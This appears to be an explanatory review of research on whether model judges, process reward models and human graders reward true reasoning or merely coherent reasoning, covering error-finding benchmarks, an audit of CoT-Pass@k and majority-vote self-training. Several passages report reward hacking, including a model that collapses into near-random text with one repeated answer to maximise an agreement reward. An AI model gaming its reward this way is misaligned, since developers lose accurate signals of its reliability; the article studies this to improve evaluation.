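For 30 of the runs, Shen and colleagues found a point where starting over with only the remaining steps looked better than continuing. They made eight fresh attempts for each, and 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing with the old history. The agent and tasks were the same in both cases, but a fresh attempt discards everything in the old history, including true findings, so the gain can't be attributed to removing false statements alone.

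## Whether graders can tell a true step from a coherent one

Shen and colleagues restarted failed agents and found that most of the steps language models had marked as first mistakes had not lowered the agent's chance of success. Developers still use such marks to compare and train models, so it matters whether graders respond to truth or to something that usually accompanies it.

### Three ways to score a chain

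A grader can score the final answer, each step, or a quality such as coherence or agreement with other attempts. Take two more solutions to the bakery problem:

- **Tidy and false:** "6 × 12 = 72 rolls. 72 − 45 = 37 left. 37 − 7 = 30 left. 30 ÷ 5 = 6 bags."
- **Untidy and true:** "There are 20 rolls to pack. 45 + 7 = 52 have gone. The bakery made 6 × 12 = 72. 20 ÷ 5 = 4 bags."

| What the grader counts | Tidy, false | Untidy, true |
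|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 0 | 1 |
| Correct statements | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Statements whose numbers come from the question or an earlier line | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Same answer as most other attempts, if most forget to borrow | 1 | 0 |

The true chain loses a point for coherence because it gives the 20 before the lines that justify it. Averaging the score for correct statements with the score for coherence leaves the two chains tied at 0.875. CONNER's quality score for background passages adds coherence to factuality, so higher coherence can offset lower factuality there too.

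A grader can count correct statements only if it can do the subtraction. Developers often use a *process reward model* for this, which is trained to estimate the probability that a step is correct, given the question and the steps so far. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if such a model rewards steps for looking plausible, the model being trained with it may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

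### Finding the wrong step

von Recum and colleagues tested whether models can find the first wrong step in a chain, using a benchmark called BIG-Bench Mistake. This table shows how often some of the models named the right step:

| Model | Closing brackets | Logical deduction | Arithmetic | Tracking swapped objects | Sorting words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17% | 41% | 44% | 62% | 35% |
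| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 36% | 25% | 78% | 87% | 29% |
| Qwen3-30B, Instruct | 15% | 57% | 76% | 83% | 3% |
| Qwen3-30B, Thinking | 38% | 77% | 76% | 84% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74% | 78% | 91% | 92% | 51% |
| o3 | 89% | 83% | 91% | 92% | 64% |

Models have become better at finding errors since GPT-4, but the distilled Llama, a reasoning model, did worse than GPT-4 on deduction and sorting. Of the two Qwen3 models, which are the same size, the thinking version did much better on three tasks and about the same on arithmetic and swapped objects, so the benefit of thinking seems to depend on the task.

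Engineering problems are closer to ordinary use than these tasks, which have simple rules and let a program check every step. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) uses 150 templates to generate engineering problems along with every intermediate value of a correct solution. To find flawed steps behind right answers, a program redid each calculation it could read, and a language model judged the remaining steps with the correct solution in view. On 300 responses that experts had labelled step by step, the two checks together found only 36% of the flawed steps behind correct answers.

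The arithmetic check's flags are usually correct. An expert reviewed 189 of them and confirmed 171 as real slips. Among the 11 models that Gull and colleagues tested, the share of right answers with a flagged slip ranged from 0.6% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 23.2% for Qwen3-235B. Qwen's figure is higher partly because it shows more work. The check could read about ten calculations in each Qwen response and three in each DeepSeek response. If slips are independent, Qwen made one in about 2.6% of its calculations and gpt-oss-20b in about 4%, although the check flagged a smaller share of gpt-oss-20b's right answers (14.7%). A grader that counts flawed solutions therefore penalises models for writing out their work.

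Mistakes about principles were harder to detect than mistakes in arithmetic. Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with right answers. The automatic checks flagged none of them, and each of four language models labelled at most about a third of them as errors.

### People looking for planted errors

People can find errors well in short chains, but how well depends on the format. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people solutions by GPT-5 in six formats. Some of the solutions contained one planted error.

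| Format | Found the wrong step | Flagged a correct chain | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Subproblems solved in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Most common of several chains | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Reusable template, filled in | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors. A plan may make a solution look well organised without making its steps easier to check.

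Each person judged one chain per format in this part of the study, so the two error figures for each format together come from at most 50 judgments. The difference between false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% could be due to three or four people's judgments. The comparison is also uneven because Lim and colleagues planted errors in only two of the formats on factual questions. The larger differences in finding errors are harder to explain by chance.

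The chains had about four steps on average, but a reasoning model's chain can have over a hundred. In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced users tried to find errors in a long chain. They complained about its length and repetition, and several could not work out which earlier statements a conclusion depended on.

Chen and colleagues built a tool that checks truth and coherence separately. A language model lists the premises of each step, a search program looks for evidence for its factual claims, and a logic program called Z3 tests whether the step follows from its premises. Suppose a chain dates the launch of the Hubble telescope to 1992 and then subtracts 1992 from 2025. The subtraction follows from the date, so it passes the logic test, but the date fails the fact check because the launch was in 1990. The tool relies on language models to list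 the premises and translate each step into logic, and they can make mistakes in either task.

### How a right answer affects the grade

A grader can avoid checking the steps by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested for this with flawed mathematics solutions that still had the expected answer. They removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step or replaced the argument with a circular one. A grader passed if it gave the solution less than full marks.

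The frontier models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but they graded the flawed solutions much less reliably. GPT-5 marked down 52% of them, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, marked down 83%. People marked down 74.5% of the flawed solutions and solved 81% of the problems. The comparison slightly favours people, who saw only grade-school problems, while the models also graded harder ones. People were close to chance at noticing a deleted step.

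Some of these flaws are debatable. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution invents a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and declares that there are 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. But the solution also mentions that 20 and its double make 60, which is enough to confirm the answer. Some teachers might also have given it full marks.

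An experiment on four open models gives better evidence that the answer influenced the grade. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that these models had accepted, added 1 to each final answer and left the reasoning unchanged. This reversed between 51% and 87% of the verdicts, depending on the model.

Many models gave full marks to the shuffled solutions, in which every step is true but the order makes no sense. This complicates the idea that graders simply favour coherence. To isolate the effect of coherence, researchers have to make the answer wrong and vary whether the reasoning agrees with it.

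### The same wrong number throughout

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, did this while auditing a published measure of reasoning. The usual measure, Pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If c of n attempts are right, researchers estimate it as

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With one right attempt out of four, Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%. CoT-Pass@k uses the same formula, but an attempt counts towards c only if its answer is right and a model judge also approves its reasoning. If the judge rejects the one right attempt, the score falls to zero. The measure is meant to separate sound reasoning from lucky guesses, which works only if the judge notices bad reasoning.

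Taşaltı and colleagues took 720 correct solutions by two Qwen3.5 models to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. They made four altered copies of each:

1. **Middle number:** they changed one number in the middle of the solution.
2. **Missing ending:** they deleted the last quarter of the reasoning but kept the answer.
3. **Wrong answer:** they changed only the final answer.
4. **Consistent wrong answer:** they replaced every occurrence of the right answer with the same wrong number.

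In the bakery problem, the wrong-answer copy might end "20 ÷ 5 = 4, so the baker fills 5 bags". The consistent copy would end "20 ÷ 5 = 5, so the baker fills 5 bags". It contains one more false statement, but its conclusion now matches the equation before it.

Three judges read every version three times, using the measure's own prompt, which tells the judge to put strong emphasis on the reasoning. R1-distill is the judge that the measure's creators used, and the other two are larger. The table shows how often approvals outnumbered rejections:

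| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Middle number | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Missing ending | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Wrong answer | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Consistent wrong answer | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of a solution made no measurable difference to any judge. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 usually rejected a solution when only its final answer was wrong, but they accepted wrong answers more often when the reasoning supported those answers. Qwen3.6's acceptance rate rose by 20 percentage points, to more than half. If these judges were checking the mathematics, the extra false statements should have lowered acceptance.

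V4-Flash still rejected three quarters of the consistent wrong answers. R1-distill, the original judge, accepted fewer of them than of the plain wrong answers, and it's unclear why. Acceptance also depended on how far the answer was from the true value. Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of consistent wrong answers within 1% of the true value, but only 26% of those more than double it. The judges can apparently estimate the answer roughly, and a coherent argument helps most when the false answer is close to that estimate.

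The result for the middle number is less clear. On four of the five problem sets, a typical solution was 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used the altered number. A reader might reasonably see some of these changes as typing errors. That objection doesn't apply to the consistent wrong answers, because their conclusions are false.

The judges missed the errors in all three languages. But the models had written most of their reasoning on the Turkish and Portuguese problems in English or a mixture of languages, so the audit provides little evidence about how well the judges assess reasoning written in Turkish or Portuguese.

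### What the audit means for the measure

CoT-Pass@k adds almost no information to Pass@k if the judge approves nearly every solution with a right answer. For two older Qwen2.5 models, each tested with and without instruction tuning, Pass@64 was on average 19.7 points higher than CoT-Pass@64. For newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, the gap was 4.1 points. The same judge approved 62% of the older models' right-answer solutions and 95% of the newer models'.

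The newer models may reason better. The judge rejected more than a third of the older models' right-answer solutions, so it responds to something other than the answer. The older models may have made cruder errors than the planted ones, which were small. But because the judge misses such small errors, its approval doesn't establish that the newer models' reasoning is sound. The comparison at 64 attempts is also lenient, because a problem counts as solved if the judge approves even one of dozens of right-answer solutions.

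Part of the remaining gap arose because judges reached their token limits. When Gemma 4 judged solutions by Qwen3.5 models, it reached its limit in 33% to 54% of cases, usually before giving a verdict. Counting those cases as approvals removed 93% of the gap measured with Gemma 4 in thinking mode.

Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a judge publish how it responds to planted errors, a test that needs only a few hundred solutions. They also recommend that anyone who uses a measure that relies on a judge report it beside the version without one.

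### Text that looks like reasoning

*C2-Faith* (2026) compared steps in which OpenAI's o4-mini detected a planted error with steps in which it missed one. The model missed more errors in steps with procedural words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute", and detected more in steps with fractions, roots or sums, which give it something definite to check.

A judge can also fill a gap in an argument without flagging it. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution concludes that something is controlled because it is operational and has dispensers. The rule that connects these facts is among the premises, but the solution never uses it. A formal checker rejected the step, but every model judge accepted it. Filling the gap does no harm if the judge only has to decide whether the conclusion is true, but it does if the judge has to decide whether the solution proves it.

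*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that weak judges were more inclined to accept a wrong answer when fluent reasoning accompanied it. Strong judges were more selective, but well-written false chains still misled them. Judges can also give credit for unfinished reasoning. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to grade responses against a reference answer, then reviewed a sample of its disagreements with a stricter program. In nine of these cases, the response had no marked final answer. GPT-5.5 was wrong in eight of the nine, each time because it credited reasoning that stopped before reaching an answer.

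The problem persists in research-level mathematics, where a judge may be unable to solve the question it is grading. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen3 judges scored 53% of wrong solutions above their own average for the same question. The researchers also read 112 wrong solutions that another judge had rated above average and their own method had rated below average. Of these, 71% skipped over steps that needed justification.

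Process reward models have similar weaknesses, perhaps partly because of their training data. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that even a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first serious error. Most training examples are therefore labelled correct, and a model trained on them learns to approve too many steps, including some that are merely fluent and locally plausible. *CoLD* (2025) found that these models also score longer steps higher than equally correct shorter ones. In Sun and colleagues' test of flawed solutions with right answers, process reward models failed in much the same way as general reasoning models, despite being trained to score steps.

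### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A biased judge makes a test less informative, and in reinforcement learning the bias also affects what the model learns. The simplest case is a reward for agreement, which needs neither a judge nor an answer key.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt each problem 32 times. An attempt got a reward of 1 if it gave the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 20 attempts at the bakery problem answer 6 bags and 12 answer 4. Measured against the group's average, the rewards are:

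| Answer | Reward for the true answer | Reward for the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bags (12 attempts) | +0.625 | −0.375 − 0.25 = −0.625 |
| 6 bags (20 attempts) | −0.375 | +0.375 |

The majority reward makes the wrong answer more likely on this problem. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, the probability of the model's most common answer approaches 1 under such a reward, whether or not that answer is true.

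The early results were nevertheless very good. With two sets of training problems, Shafayat and colleagues' method matched the best scores from training on true answers when tested on separate competition problems. With a harder set, DAPO, it reached about 75% of the final performance of ordinary training. With each of the three sets, the model's best score was roughly twice its score before training.

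On DAPO, the model's accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while its reward for agreement jumped. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same answer to almost every problem. This maximizes the majority reward, because 32 identical answers always agree. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the easier sets after more than two passes through the data. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority-vote training for three other Qwen models. A variant that also used reworded questions stayed stable.

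Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse. They could stop training at the peak, which they identified using true answers to 1% of the DAPO problems. They could use the original model's majority answers as targets, which kept the targets fixed as the model changed. Or they could train on the easiest third of the problems, which they could select without an answer key by picking those on which the model's answers agreed most.

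### Why wrong votes can cancel out

The early gains are puzzling if the reward only reinforces what the model already tends to say. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation based on how each training step adds up changes from many problems and applies the total to the whole model. Wrong majority answers to unrelated problems push the model in unrelated directions, so their effects tend to cancel, while right answers push it in a shared direction.

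To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the total change under various rewards with the change under true answers. They used the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. These are estimates for Qwen3-1.7B at the start of training:

| Reward | Responses scored wrongly | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
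| True answers, with random errors | 20% | 1.01 |
| True answers, with errors that depend on length | 20% | 0.29 |
| True answers, with errors that depend on length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.98 |
| The model's confidence, adjusted for length | – | 0.97 |
| Length alone | – | −0.42 |

(Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.) Random errors did not harm the direction, even when a fifth of the scores were wrong. The same number of errors harmed it badly when they all followed one rule that marked the longest right responses as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as right.

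A grader that prefers fluent text also applies one rule to every problem, so its mistakes should not cancel out. In this test, though, the learned reward model and the confidence reward were only slightly off in direction. The confidence reward did worse on two instruction-trained Llama models, with cosines between 0.76 and 0.79. All these figures are for models that have not yet learned to exploit the reward.

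Majority votes can share an error too. If a model forgets to borrow in every subtraction problem, its wrong votes will all reinforce the same mistake. Wilson and colleagues expect agreement rewards to fail in subjects with widespread misconceptions, or when training returns to the same problems many times.

In their own training runs, 20 steps with the majority reward raised Qwen3-4B's single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 problems by 24 points, compared with 26 points with true answers. Accuracy from a vote over 64 attempts rose by only 2.6 points with the majority reward but by 9.9 with true answers. The majority reward mostly taught the model to give on its first try an answer it could already reach by voting.

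These runs may have been too short to show a collapse. They covered about 5,000 problems, while Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after roughly 6,400 to 9,600. One warning sign was that the share of responses with a readable answer fell from 84% to 75% between steps 8 and 20.

The two studies disagree about whether to use votes from the original model or fresh votes from the model being trained. Wilson and colleagues found that the original model's votes capture much less of the change that true answers would produce, and recommend fresh votes. Shafayat and colleagues found that the original model's votes worked about as well as fresh ones and kept training stable. Fresh votes may be better for any one training step but riskier over a long run, because the model can change them.

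### The case for scoring coherence

Coherence and agreement are easy to measure and often accompany truth. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual argument for voting, which holds when attempts err independently and are right more than half the time. Many fields also have no answer key to use instead, and Shafayat and colleagues doubled a model's scores without one.

If two statements in a chain contradict each other, a reader can tell that at least one is false without knowing which. Agreement is weaker evidence of truth than contradiction is of error, because false statements can also agree.

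Training a model on a coherence score can make the score useless for identifying sound chains. Suppose that half of all chains are sound, and that a grader rates 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones as coherent. Choosing a chain rated coherent then raises the chance of getting a sound one from 50% to 60%. If training raises the share of unsound chains rated coherent to 90%, the chance falls back to 50%. A developer could therefore keep the score out of the reward and use it to choose which chains a person should check first.

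Scoring the truth of each step would avoid this problem, but good step scores are hard to produce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites work in which such scores greatly improved mathematical reasoning, but *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested scores based on model judges, matching intermediate values, and the model's uncertainty. None of these scores helped at any of three model sizes on either of two datasets.

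### When the final answer is enough

Scoring only the answer makes sense if a program or person can check it reliably, lucky guesses are rare, and nobody will use the reasoning afterwards. A user who wants to know how many bags to order has no reason to reject a correct answer of "4" just because the reasoning contained an error. Scoring only the final result isn't enough for an agent, because its actions along the way can do harm even if the result passes the check.

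Lucky guesses are more common when there are fewer possible answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models rarely reached right answers to mathematics problems by invalid reasoning. But a model can guess which of two responses people preferred and be right half the time, and on that task 26% to 44% of the models' judgments were right despite a flawed explanation.

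The finding about mathematics may be too favourable, because a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the reasoning. Zheng and colleagues' experts found a wrong step in 19% of correct answers to competition problems. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) instead scored solutions by how well they covered the expected steps, and gave 66 of 996 correct answers a low score.

The final answer is also not enough when a test is meant to measure a particular skill. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes models that answered science questions correctly using invalid shortcuts, avoiding the reasoning the questions were meant to test. Someone who used those scores to predict performance on new problems could be badly misled, since the shortcuts may not work there.

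### When the text is the product

Some text has to be sound because people will use the text itself. When a model is asked to prove a theorem, it is given the conclusion, so a grader that checks only the conclusion would pass any attempt. A proof that skips an essential step has failed even if the theorem is true. A formal proof checker is the best grader where one is available, because it doesn't fill in missing steps and its result doesn't depend on style. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement has the same meaning as the original problem.

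Medical explanations rarely allow such a check. A doctor may use a model's explanation to choose a treatment or the next test, so a false statement in it can do harm even if the diagnosis is correct. The training method in *FaithMed* (2026) scores each step against a rubric for asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it and assessing the result, and compares the step with others written in similar situations with similar evidence. This rewards sound procedure, but a model could appraise a clinical trial using the correct terms and still get the trial's result wrong, so the grader must also compare the step with the evidence.

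The same is true of research reports, where a false claim can fit well with everything around it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether model judges noticed that an answer relied on a technical standard that a newer one had replaced. When the judges had the text of both standards, GPT-5.5 identified 46 of 48 such faults for the right reason, and Gemini identified 43. In a pilot test where Gemini had only the citation, it objected to all 24 faulty answers but gave the right reason for only 11.
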